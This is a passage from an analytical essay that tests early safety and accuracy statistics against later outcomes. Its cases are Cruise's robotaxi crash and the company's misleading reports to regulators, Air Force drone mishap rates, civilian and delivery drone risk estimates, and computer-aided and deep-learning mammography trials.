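More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably disrupted three of the showings. Cruise kept operating, citing its overall safety record, and left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

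The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

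Withholding information distorts rates most when they are based on very few events. Omitting one of Cruise's 23 collisions would lower its overall collision rate by 4%, whereas omitting a fleet's only severe crash would lower its severe-crash rate to zero. NHTSA did learn of this collision, but anyone using the first two reports would have attributed the injuries to the Nissan and the initial impact, and missed what the robotaxi did afterwards. More miles don't remove this bias or the bias from underreporting.

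### How far one severe crash changes the rate

Cruise's driverless mileage at the time of the crash is uncertain. Cruise drove 63% of the nearly 3.3 million driverless test miles recorded in California in 2023, or about 2.1 million, according to state data reported by Claims Journal (2024). These data exclude earlier years, other states and Cruise's paid service. The table therefore uses three possible totals and assumes no earlier severe crash. The human benchmark, taken from Waymo, is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles.

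| Driverless miles | Severe crashes per million miles, if none (95% interval) | If one (95% interval) | Chance that human drivers would have at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 (0 to 1.84) | 0.50 (0.01 to 2.79) | 34% |
| 3 million | 0 (0 to 1.23) | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 47% |
| 5 million | 0 (0 to 0.74) | 0.20 (0.01 to 1.11) | 65% |

At 3 million miles, one severe crash raises the estimated rate from zero to about 60% above the human benchmark. The upper limit on the rate rises by only half, because 3 million miles without a severe crash had not ruled out a high rate. If the fleet stops because of that crash, dividing one crash by the miles driven also tends to overstate the danger.

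The October crash is therefore poor evidence that Cruise's favourable collision rates were wrong. Human drivers would also have had a fair chance of a severe crash over the same distance, and that chance was probably higher in San Francisco, where injuries are more common than in Waymo's other cities. The benchmark and the way collisions were sorted are better reasons to doubt the 65% figure, and both were open to criticism before anyone was hurt. Cruise's cars may still have had fewer ordinary collisions than ride-hail drivers. IIHS could not test this with its 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes because it had no mileage for them.

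Even an accurate collision rate would have been little help in estimating the risk of severe crashes. Cruise estimated that the dragging fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 3% to 26% chance of having such a collision within 3 million miles. The fault alone would add 0.01 to 0.1 of these collisions per million miles, up to about half the human rate of severe crashes if every one caused a serious injury. Several faults of this kind could make a fleet more dangerous than human drivers even if each was unlikely to appear in a million miles.

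By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed about 14 million miles without a severe crash to show that its rate was no higher than the human benchmark. With only one severe crash, it would have needed about 23 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars never returned to service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

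## Military and civilian drones

Uber's and Cruise's fleets stopped soon after their serious crashes, but the US Air Force kept flying its drones despite a poor early safety record. The Predator, a light surveillance drone that later carried missiles, served from 1996 to March 2018. The larger Reaper entered service in 2007 and is still flying. A pilot and a sensor operator control each aircraft from the ground, often by satellite, so the accident rates include failures of the aircraft, the crew and the data link.

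The Air Force's main safety measure is Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. A Class A mishap is an accident that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs more than a set amount. Losses to enemy fire do not count. The cost threshold was $1 million (U.S. Air Force, 2003), rose to $2 million from fiscal 2010 (Cowsert, 2012, *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*), and is now $2.5 million (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*). Raising the threshold removes some damaged aircraft from the count, but a destroyed Predator, which cost about $4.5 million, qualifies at all three levels.

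### The Predator's early rates

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a Congressional Research Service report to Congress by Bone and Bolkcom (April 2003), put the accident rate for drones at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. The Defense Department's reliability study of the same year had much lower rates for the Predator, which Peck, in *Pentagon unhappy about drone aircraft reliability*, gives as 43 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the first version and 31 for the second. The rate for the Army's smaller Hunter had fallen from an initial 255 to 16.

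The Predator's loss rate was about five to nine times that of two crewed Air Force aircraft, far below the ratio of 100 that may have described the early Hunter. Between fiscal 2001 and 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft, according to research quoted in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018).

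The table compares these early figures with later annual rates for all large Air Force drones. The later rates come from Cowsert, Air Force Times (2022) and Air Force Times (2024).

| Period (fiscal years) | What the rate covers | Drones, per 100,000 hours | Crewed aircraft, per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 2003 study | Predator mishaps, first version | 43 | – |
| Up to the 2003 study | Predator mishaps, second version | 31 | – |
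| 2001–2005 | Predators lost | 14.2 | 3.0 (U-2), 1.6 (A-10) |
| 2011 | Class A mishaps, all drones | 3.83 | – |
| 2016 | Class A mishaps, all drones | 3.58 | – |
| 2021 | Class A mishaps, all drones | 1.96 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | Class A mishaps, all drones | 2.91 | 1.18 |

The safety of the Air Force's drones improved more than the Pentagon had expected. In 2003, the Pentagon set targets of an accident rate below 25 by 2009 and below 15 by 2015. By 2011, the Air Force's rate was about a quarter of the 2015 target.

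Some of that drop came from better aircraft, but the Predator itself also improved. Cowsert reports 78 Class A mishaps from 1994 to October 2010 and 19 in the next two years. Judging from the known yearly totals, the Predator flew roughly 750,000 hours in the first period, a rate of about 10 mishaps per 100,000 hours. It flew about 239,000 hours in fiscal 2011, and if it flew as much in 2012, the rate fell to about 4 per 100,000. The higher cost threshold explains an unknown part of the difference.

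The 2003 rate of 31 per 100,000 hours overpredicted the later rate of 4 by a factor of about eight. Chance can't explain the drop. The loss rate of 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours is based on 17 or 18 aircraft, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 23. The later rate is well below that interval, even though it also includes repairable drones.

### Two disputes about the same record

In June 2012, *Drones Most Accident-Prone U.S. Air Force Craft* (McGarry, 2012) reported a combined rate of 9.31 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. The average for the whole Air Force fleet was 3.03. Three months later, the Air Force published its rate of 3.83 for fiscal 2011. The 9.31 and 3.83 figures can both be right, because McGarry's appears to be an average over each aircraft's whole history. Such an average still includes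 every crash from the 1990s, so it predicts the next year's rate poorly even though it describes the past fairly.

A critic writing in Time doubted the Air Force's claim that it had cut the Predator's mishap rate from 28 to 7.6, because its accident reports listed only three Reaper crashes since 2006 when the press had reported more. The complaint about the published reports was reasonable, but the decline in the rate doesn't depend on them. The Air Force Safety Center keeps a separate table of mishaps, and the rates that Jaussi and Hoffmann took from it imply 11 or 12 Class A mishaps in the Reaper's first 100,000 flight hours alone.

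A low hourly accident rate can also result in many major accidents. Almost half the Predators that the Air Force bought were in a major accident, according to the Daily Herald. Each aircraft flew thousands of hours, so even a moderate hourly risk added up.

### Comparing aircraft at the same stage

Drones looked unsafe in the early 2000s partly because analysts compared a new drone with older crewed aircraft. Before the 2001–2005 comparison began, the A-10 had flown more than 3.7 million hours, compared with 17,476 for the Predator. Jaussi and Hoffmann instead compared the Reaper with crewed aircraft after equal numbers of flight hours. The first three rows below give their average rates from each aircraft's introduction. The last row, calculated from these, covers the period after the first 100,000 hours.

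| Flight hours | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| First 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| First 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| From 100,000 to 1,139,063 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The Reaper had about 40 Class A mishaps in its first 1.14 million hours, and the F-16 fighter had about 77. The Reaper's count is 48% lower, with a 95% interval of 25% to 65% if mishaps are treated as Poisson counts. The difference between the Reaper and the F-15 could easily be due to chance.

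Jaussi and Hoffmann say they used a chi-square test to describe the data, and they call this an unusual application. The test treats the average at each stage as a separate sample, even though each average includes all the mishaps from earlier stages. The mishap counts don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion as the test for the F-16 and F-15.

Comparing the aircraft at equal flight hours is not entirely fair, because the F-16's design is decades older and it flies more violent missions. The long-range B-1 bomber had a much lower early mishap rate than the Reaper, at 5.3 per 100,000 hours after its first 100,000 hours, though by 506,250 hours their rates were level. A Predator could also stay up for more than 24 hours, so it took off and landed far less often per flight hour than a fighter. If landings cause many of the accidents, drones would compare less well per flight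 than per hour.

The Reaper's early rate of 11.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours was about four times the rate of 2.7 that followed. The early rate was based on only 11 or 12 mishaps, so its 95% interval was wide, at about 5.5 to 20, but still didn't include 2.7. A forecaster could have done much better by looking at older aircraft. Between 100,000 and 1.14 million hours, the cumulative rate fell by 55% for the F-16, 63% for the F-15 and 69% for the A-10. Applying those declines to the Reaper's 11.5 predicts a cumulative rate of 3.6 to 5.1, close to the actual rate of 3.5.

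That forecast relies on hindsight, including in the choice of aircraft, but all three had flown those hours long before the Reaper existed. Someone in 2003 could have made the same calculation for the Predator, but they would have had to believe that a remotely piloted aircraft would improve the way piloted ones had. That was not obvious when the Pentagon still had so many complaints about component failures.

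### Why the rate fell, and why it stopped falling

Cowsert quotes Air Force analysts who credit better pilot training and changes to the airframe. The Reaper and Global Hawk also have backup systems like those of crewed aircraft. General Atomics had designed the Predator to be light and cheap.

The Predator also entered service in a hurry. In work reviewed by Jaussi and Hoffmann, researchers attributed problems with its control stations, manuals and initial training to the Air Force's decision to acquire it as a technology demonstration. To meet demand from combat commanders, the Air Force ordered test configurations in large numbers. The early rate therefore reflected an unfinished system and crews who were still learning to use it.

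Researchers never agreed on how often people were to blame for drone accidents, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from hardware. The Pentagon's 2003 study attributed 17% of mishaps to human error. Adams (2005) describes an Air Force review that found human factors in 133 of 221 drone accidents across the services, or 60.2%. A later study of 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps found human error in 42% and identified it as the main cause in 59% of those, or about a quarter of the total. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count every accident in which someone made a mistake or only those that the mistake mainly caused.

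One Reaper crash shows how hard it is to separate pilot error from poor control station design. A crew took over the aircraft at 8,500 feet without realising that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they engaged the setting, the drone began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that switched off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. He then returned to his handover checklist while the nose was still too high, missed the stall warnings, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. Investigators blamed the pilot's priorities and his failure to notice the warnings, but a pilot on board would also have felt the aircraft slowing and shaking. Either better training or a different control station might have prevented the accident.

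The mishap rate had dropped sharply as crews gained practice and had largely levelled out by 2018, according to Air Force Times (2018). The newspaper reported four Class A mishaps in 292,000 Reaper flight hours in fiscal 2017, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours. A later Air Force table lists six for the same year, which raises the rate to 2.1, so even a mature fleet's latest figure may need correcting.

The rise in the drone mishap rate from 1.96 in 2021 to 2.91 in 2023 could easily be due to chance, because at around 300,000 flight hours a year those rates correspond to about six and nine mishaps. In both years, the drone rate was more than twice the crewed rate.

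Hardware faults also continue to occur. In 2024 a Reaper's propeller came loose from the engine over the Mediterranean. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that the manufacturer suspected a retaining ring with a history of excessive wear. The aircraft was only about halfway to the 3,000 flight hours at which mechanics would have replaced the part. Investigators couldn't confirm the cause because nobody recovered the wreckage. According to Task & Purpose, accident reports since 2021 describe 12 Reapers lost outside combat, some to mechanical failure and others to pilot error.

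### Losses in combat

In 2026 the accident rate had almost no bearing on how many Reapers survived, because so many were lost in the war with Iran. The war began on February 28, and by April 9 the United States had reportedly lost 24 Reapers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). TechRadar's *45 MQ-9 Reaper drones have been destroyed in the Iran war* put the losses by August at about 45 from a pre-war fleet of about 185. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Air Force general had told the Senate in May that about 135 remained. These figures are slightly inconsistent, and the military has not published a full account of its losses.

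Over much the same period, the Air Force's safety record looked excellent. By late May it had recorded 11 Class A mishaps in 2026 across all its aircraft, giving it the lowest rate of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even over a full year of flying at the 2017 level of 292,000 hours, 45 lost Reapers would amount to 15 per 100,000 hours. That is several times the recent accident rate and slightly more than the Air Force's Predator loss rate in the early 2000s.

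Leaving out enemy fire makes sense for finding faulty parts or poor training, but it makes the accident rate a bad guide to how many drones a country will have left. The Pentagon's early purchasing plans overestimated losses. The critic in Time inferred from them that the Pentagon expected to lose 92 to 140 Reapers by 2017, more than twice the roughly 40 Class A mishaps in the first 1.14 million hours. The accident rate did improve, but in places where few opponents could shoot a Reaper down.

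### Drone sightings

The early safety data for civilian drones were counts of alarming reports, without rates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, began collecting pilots' reports of drone sightings in 2014. In August 2015 it announced that pilots had reported more than 650 sightings so far that year, compared with 238 in all of 2014. It then released 764 reports covering November 2014 to August 2015.

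*A Closer Look at the FAA's Drone Data* (2015), by the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents model aircraft hobbyists, found that only 27 of the 764 reports it reviewed, or 3.5%, explicitly described a near miss. The academy had an interest in a low number, and its method favoured one, because a pilot could report a drone 50 feet away without using the words "near miss".

Gettinger and Michel of Bard College, in *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (2015), used a broader definition of a close encounter, which included drones within 500 feet of an aircraft. Of 921 incidents, they classed 327 (about 36%) as close encounters. The tenfold gap between the two studies comes almost entirely from their different definitions. Neither team could check whether the object was a drone or how far away it had been, and a pilot may see it for only a second or two.

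Nobody could calculate a collision rate from the sightings, because nobody knew what share of the reports involved real drones or how likely such an encounter was to end in a collision. There was also no measure of exposure, such as the hours that drones and aircraft spent in the same airspace. As with Tesla's crash reports, which lacked mileage, the missing exposure data was a bigger problem than the small number of events. Sightings could have doubled because drones had become twice as common, because they were flying closer to aircraft, or because pilots had read about drones and started looking for them.

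The first confirmed collision between a civilian drone and a crewed aircraft in the United States came in September 2017, after several thousand drone sightings. A small drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island and damaged a rotor blade, but the helicopter landed safely. The NTSB found that the operator had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight. In January 2025, another drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, putting it out of service during a major wildfire.

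The FAA still receives more than 100 reports of drone sightings a month, and confirmed collisions remain few by comparison. This is good evidence that most sightings were not near misses. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster, which a single drone could cause by hitting the wrong part of an airliner's engine.

The US consumer safety agency collects injury reports from about 100 emergency departments and uses them to estimate national totals. Researchers using this data have estimated a few thousand drone injuries over several years, mostly cuts from propellers. Hospitals don't record how long people had been flying, so researchers can't calculate an injury rate per flight hour from these estimates.

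### The 250-gram limit

In November 2015 an FAA task force had to recommend which drones owners should register. It had no usable injury rate, so it built one from assumptions about a drone falling on someone's head. A drone weighing 250 grams and falling at 25 metres per second has a kinetic energy of:

½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules

The task force took 80 joules as the energy at which a blow to the head has a 30% chance of killing. It then assumed that a drone fails once every 100 flight hours, over an area with 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.00386 per square metre. One person in five is outdoors and unprotected, and each presents a target of 0.02 square metres. Multiplying these gives the expected number of deaths per flight hour:

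0.01 × 0.00386 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸

The task force judged a risk of about one death in 22 million flight hours low enough to exempt drones of 250 grams or less from registration, and the FAA adopted the limit.

The estimate depends on several inputs that were little more than careful guesses. The risk would be ten times as high if drones failed every 10 hours instead of every 100, and far lower if they flew mostly over fields. Checking the estimate directly would take about 65 million flight hours without a death, by the rule of three. The calculation also leaves out collisions with aircraft, which were the main reason for public alarm about drones.

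It was still more useful than the unverified sightings because each of its assumptions is visible. Anyone with better data on failures or falling drones can replace one number and recalculate, which more sightings would not have made possible.

### Delivery drones

Delivery companies do have exposure data, but they choose what to publish. Zipline, which began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, announced in January 2026 that it had passed 2 million deliveries and 125 million autonomous miles without a serious injury. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate is one serious injury per 42 million miles, or about 0.024 per million. Waymo's benchmark for severe crashes by human drivers, 0.21 per million miles, is almost nine times that bound.

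The evidence that Zipline's drones hurt fewer people per mile than cars do is weaker than it first appears, because many of those miles were over thinly populated parts of Africa, where a falling drone has few people to hit, and because the company itself decides which injuries are serious. Miles may also be the wrong unit, since a van can deliver dozens of parcels on one route, while a drone usually makes a separate trip for each customer. The upper limit on Zipline's rate is one serious injury per 670,000 deliveries or so, and a comparison with vans would need their injury rate per parcel.

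Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, had made more than 750,000 deliveries by early 2026. Even if none of them had seriously injured anyone, the rule of three would exclude, with 95% confidence, only serious injury rates above one in 250,000 deliveries. The drones can also cause other kinds of harm. In 2022 one came down on power lines near Brisbane and cut electricity to about 2,000 homes.

No large independent study like the IIHS analysis of Waymo has compared the safety of delivery drones with that of vans or couriers. The companies' totals are therefore best read as upper limits on particular kinds of harm, and only if their counts are complete.

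Official investigations have revealed more about the causes of drone crashes than about how often they happen. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in the rain in Oregon. Faulty readings from their laser sensors indicated that they had landed, so the software cut power to their propellers at around 200 feet. Amazon paused deliveries in Texas and Arizona in January 2025 and resumed them that spring after changing the software.

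In October 2025 two more MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, again within minutes of each other, and Amazon briefly paused deliveries there. Each pair of crashes had a shared cause, so the four crashes are closer to two events than four when estimating how often such faults appear.

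## Two generations of computer-aided mammography

Drone companies decide for themselves which injuries to count, but breast screening programmes can check their results against cancer registries, which also record the cancers that screening missed. Researchers have done this for two generations of software that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). The first, which American regulators approved in 1998, marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at again. It did not live up to its early promise in ordinary clinics. The second uses neural networks trained on large collections of past mammograms, and has so far lived up to most of its early promise.

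A radiologist reading a screening mammogram either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening.

### A fifth more cancers

In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published the best-known early result. At a community breast centre in Texas, radiologists read 12,860 screening mammograms, first unaided and then with the software's marks. With the marks, they found 19.5% more cancers. Recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of women, and the share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

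Freer told a radiology conference that no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate by 20% at one time, CancerNetwork reported. Recalls had risen by 18%, almost as much as detection, yet according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, he also said that fears of more recalls and biopsies had not come true.

The tool raised the number of cancers detected from 41 to 49, a gain of eight. The 95% interval for a count of eight is 3.5 to 15.8, so the true gain could have been from 8% to 38%. Chance alone would not have made a useless tool look good. The study's design was a bigger problem than chance.

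### What happened in ordinary clinics

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the software in 2002. Radiologists used it on under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

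Two large studies used data from a federally funded consortium that links mammogram records to cancer registries. The first, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Only seven centres installed the software in that time, so the evidence about it comes from 31,186 mammograms and 156 women with cancer. The second, by Lehman and colleagues, covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and radiologists read 495,818 of them with the software.

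The table gives each figure without the software and then with it. The intervals in the first two columns are calculated from the counts.

| | Freer and Ulissey | Seven centres, before and after | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read with the software | 12,860 | 31,186 | 495,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 3.2, then 3.8 | 4.15, then 4.20 | 4.10, then 4.06 |
| Change in cancers found (95% interval) | 8% to 38% more | 17% fewer to 24% more | 16% fewer to 15% more |
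| Sensitivity | – | 80.4%, then 84.0% | 87.3%, then 85.3% |
| Specificity | – | 90.2%, then 87.2% | 91.4%, then 91.6% |
| Recalls | 6.5%, then 7.7% | 10.1%, then 13.2% | 9.1%, then 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | – | 14.7, then 17.6 | – |

At the seven centres, false alarms rose by almost a third and biopsies by 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed. The researchers estimated that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Freer and Ulissey's figures imply about 19 recalls per additional cancer.

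The 2007 study was large, but few of the women screened with the software had cancer, so its interval for cancers found extends to a 24% increase. It therefore could not rule out the gain of a fifth that Freer and Ulissey had reported. Lehman and colleagues' interval ends at a 15% increase, which does rule out a gain that large.

Neither study was randomised, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have used the software for harder cases. To reduce such differences, they also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. The difference was statistically significant, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. The evidence that the software didn't help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

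### How radiologists responded to false marks

The software put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and only about one woman in 200 had cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

A radiologist who acted on 1% of those false marks would recall another 20 to 40 women per 1,000, if each mark belonged to a different woman. At the seven centres, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000. A radiologist who dismisses nearly every mark avoids these recalls but will probably dismiss the useful marks too. In Lehman and colleagues' data, the software did not increase recalls or the number of cancers found. Radiologists may have learned to ignore it, though digital images and newer versions of the software may also have reduced false alarms.

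Radiologists can also trust the software too much and look less carefully where it has marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag visible lesions without calcium deposits if the software had not marked them.

Freer and Ulissey's design could not detect this kind of harm. Their radiologists recorded an unaided reading before they saw the software's marks, so the software could only add cancers to the total. If a radiologist read less carefully the first time because the marks would come later, any missed cancer that the software then caught would count as a gain.

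Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of old images, had a different weakness, which was that cancer was much more common in them than in ordinary screening. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 mammograms that had been passed as clear before an interval cancer appeared. They identified 42.1% of these cancers with the software and 32.2% without it. Taking every mark seriously made sense in the study, where about one mark in 19 was on a cancer, but not when almost every woman was healthy.

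All 19 radiologists recalled more women with the software, and the overall recall rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. This increase was a warning, but it was easy to discount because nobody expects a normal recall rate in a test where a quarter of the cases are cancers.

### The Swedish trial

The early evidence for deep learning was also retrospective. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a deep learning system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that such studies suggested AI detects 20% to 40% of the interval cancers that are visible or suspected in hindsight. These studies could not show whether radiologists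 would act on the software's advice.

The MASAI trial, run in Sweden's national screening programme, randomly assigned women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to a second radiologist. The radiologists saw all the scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the image.

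*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported an interim safety analysis planned for when 80,000 women had enrolled. For the full trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reported detection and workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. Where the table gives two values, the first is for AI support.

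| | Interim analysis | Full trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 80,020 | 105,915 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 and 5.1 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Reduction in readings | 44.3% | 44.2% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% in both groups | 1.5% in both groups |
| Sensitivity | – | 80.5% and 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | – | 1.55 and 1.76 |

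The interim figures predicted the full results well, but close agreement was likely because three-quarters of the women were in both analyses. Subtracting the interim counts from the totals gives a fairer test. Among the last 26,000 or so women, radiologists found about 94 cancers with AI support and 59 without. This advantage is larger than in the interim analysis, but chance could explain the increase.

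The 44% reduction in readings was the easiest result to predict because it follows largely from the trial's rules. Dropping the second reader for scores of 1 to 9 removes nearly half of all readings, whatever the radiologists do. The percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller.

The interim analysis was misleading about the kinds of extra cancers the AI helped to find. At that point, 41 more cancers had been found in the AI group, 22 of them in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In the full trial, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

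The 12% reduction in interval cancers is the least certain result. There were about 82 with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they only just did. This is good evidence that dropping the second reader did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that the AI reduced missed cancers.

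The retrospective studies had suggested more was possible. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reported that, in Norwegian data, the version of the software tested in Sweden gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers. But a high score only brings in a second radiologist and puts a mark on the image, and both radiologists may still find no reason to recall the patient.

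### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger but not randomised. It followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

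With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that chance could explain.

These figures are adjusted because some radiologists used the AI program for mammograms already tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 6.0 without, an increase of only 8%, and the recall rate was higher with AI support (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000).

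The adjustment compared mammograms that had the same AI tag and were read by similar sets of radiologists. In a check where the AI should have made no difference, the adjustment gave an effect of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. The adjusted estimate is therefore more credible than the raw one, but it still depends on a statistical correction that a randomised trial would not have needed.

The new software in PRAIM also took up less of radiologists' attention. Its alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, fewer than 1%. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown. With the first generation, a radiologist had to look at thousands of false marks for each additional cancer.

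### Why the second set of early figures held up better

Retrospective studies favoured both generations, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict which one would work. The later studies of deep learning were more informative, partly because MASAI assigned women at random. Its groups therefore did not differ systematically in cancer risk or in how difficult their mammograms were to read, so the trial needed no correction like PRAIM's.

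Both studies also covered ordinary screening populations, in which fewer than 1% of women had cancer. Radiologists saw the same mix of software suggestions as in everyday practice, and their decisions affected patients. The studies measured the combined performance of radiologist and software, including the effect of any tendency to trust the software too much.

MASAI's researchers also chose interval cancers as the main outcome before the trial began, so finding more cancers at screening was not enough for success. But the detection rate they set in advance for the interim analysis was low. The AI group needed more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women, while standard reading found 5.1, so the AI could have missed two-fifths of those cancers and still passed.

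Better evaluation methods could have exposed the first generation's problems sooner, though they would not have made the systems work. A randomised trial with about 1,700 women in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recalls like the one at the seven centres. Detecting a 20% gain in cancers found would have required about 100,000 women per group. The harm was much easier to measure than the benefit because recalls are much more common than cancers.

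The first generation also had a large randomised trial, so randomisation alone is not enough. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, published in 2008, compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists without it, and concluded that the first arrangement could be an alternative to the second. The result was useful to European programmes with double reading, but the trial did not test whether the software helped a radiologist who would otherwise have read alone, which was the usual situation in the United States.

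Conversely, MASAI measured its 29% gain against double reading, so the figure does not necessarily apply to American clinics. The gain also depends on how a programme uses the software. Eisemann and colleagues cite another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4%.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does only harm. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it can raise the detection rate without benefiting patients. In PRAIM, the detection rate rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of that increase. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance.

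The usual reply is that most of the extra cancers in the Swedish trial were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes this as a sign of real benefit. Eisemann and colleagues add that some in situ cancers would have become invasive by the next screening, so finding them early could prevent worse disease.

But extra diagnoses account for about half of MASAI's gain in sensitivity. Its published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. Two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra diagnoses were probably either early or unnecessary, and sensitivity counts both kinds as successes. Without those 65, sensitivity in the AI group would have been about 77%, only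 3 percentage points above standard reading.

The next screening round could help separate the two explanations. If the AI found these cancers early, fewer should turn up in that group next time, but there will be no such drop if they would never have caused symptoms or shown up at a later screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

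In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI found 29% fewer of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer, with an interval of 1% to 48% fewer. The AI could not have changed how many cancers were present, so either these radiologists missed some, the groups still differed after the adjustment, or the result is due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers and the next screening round after two to three years.

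### One product, and radiologists who depend on it

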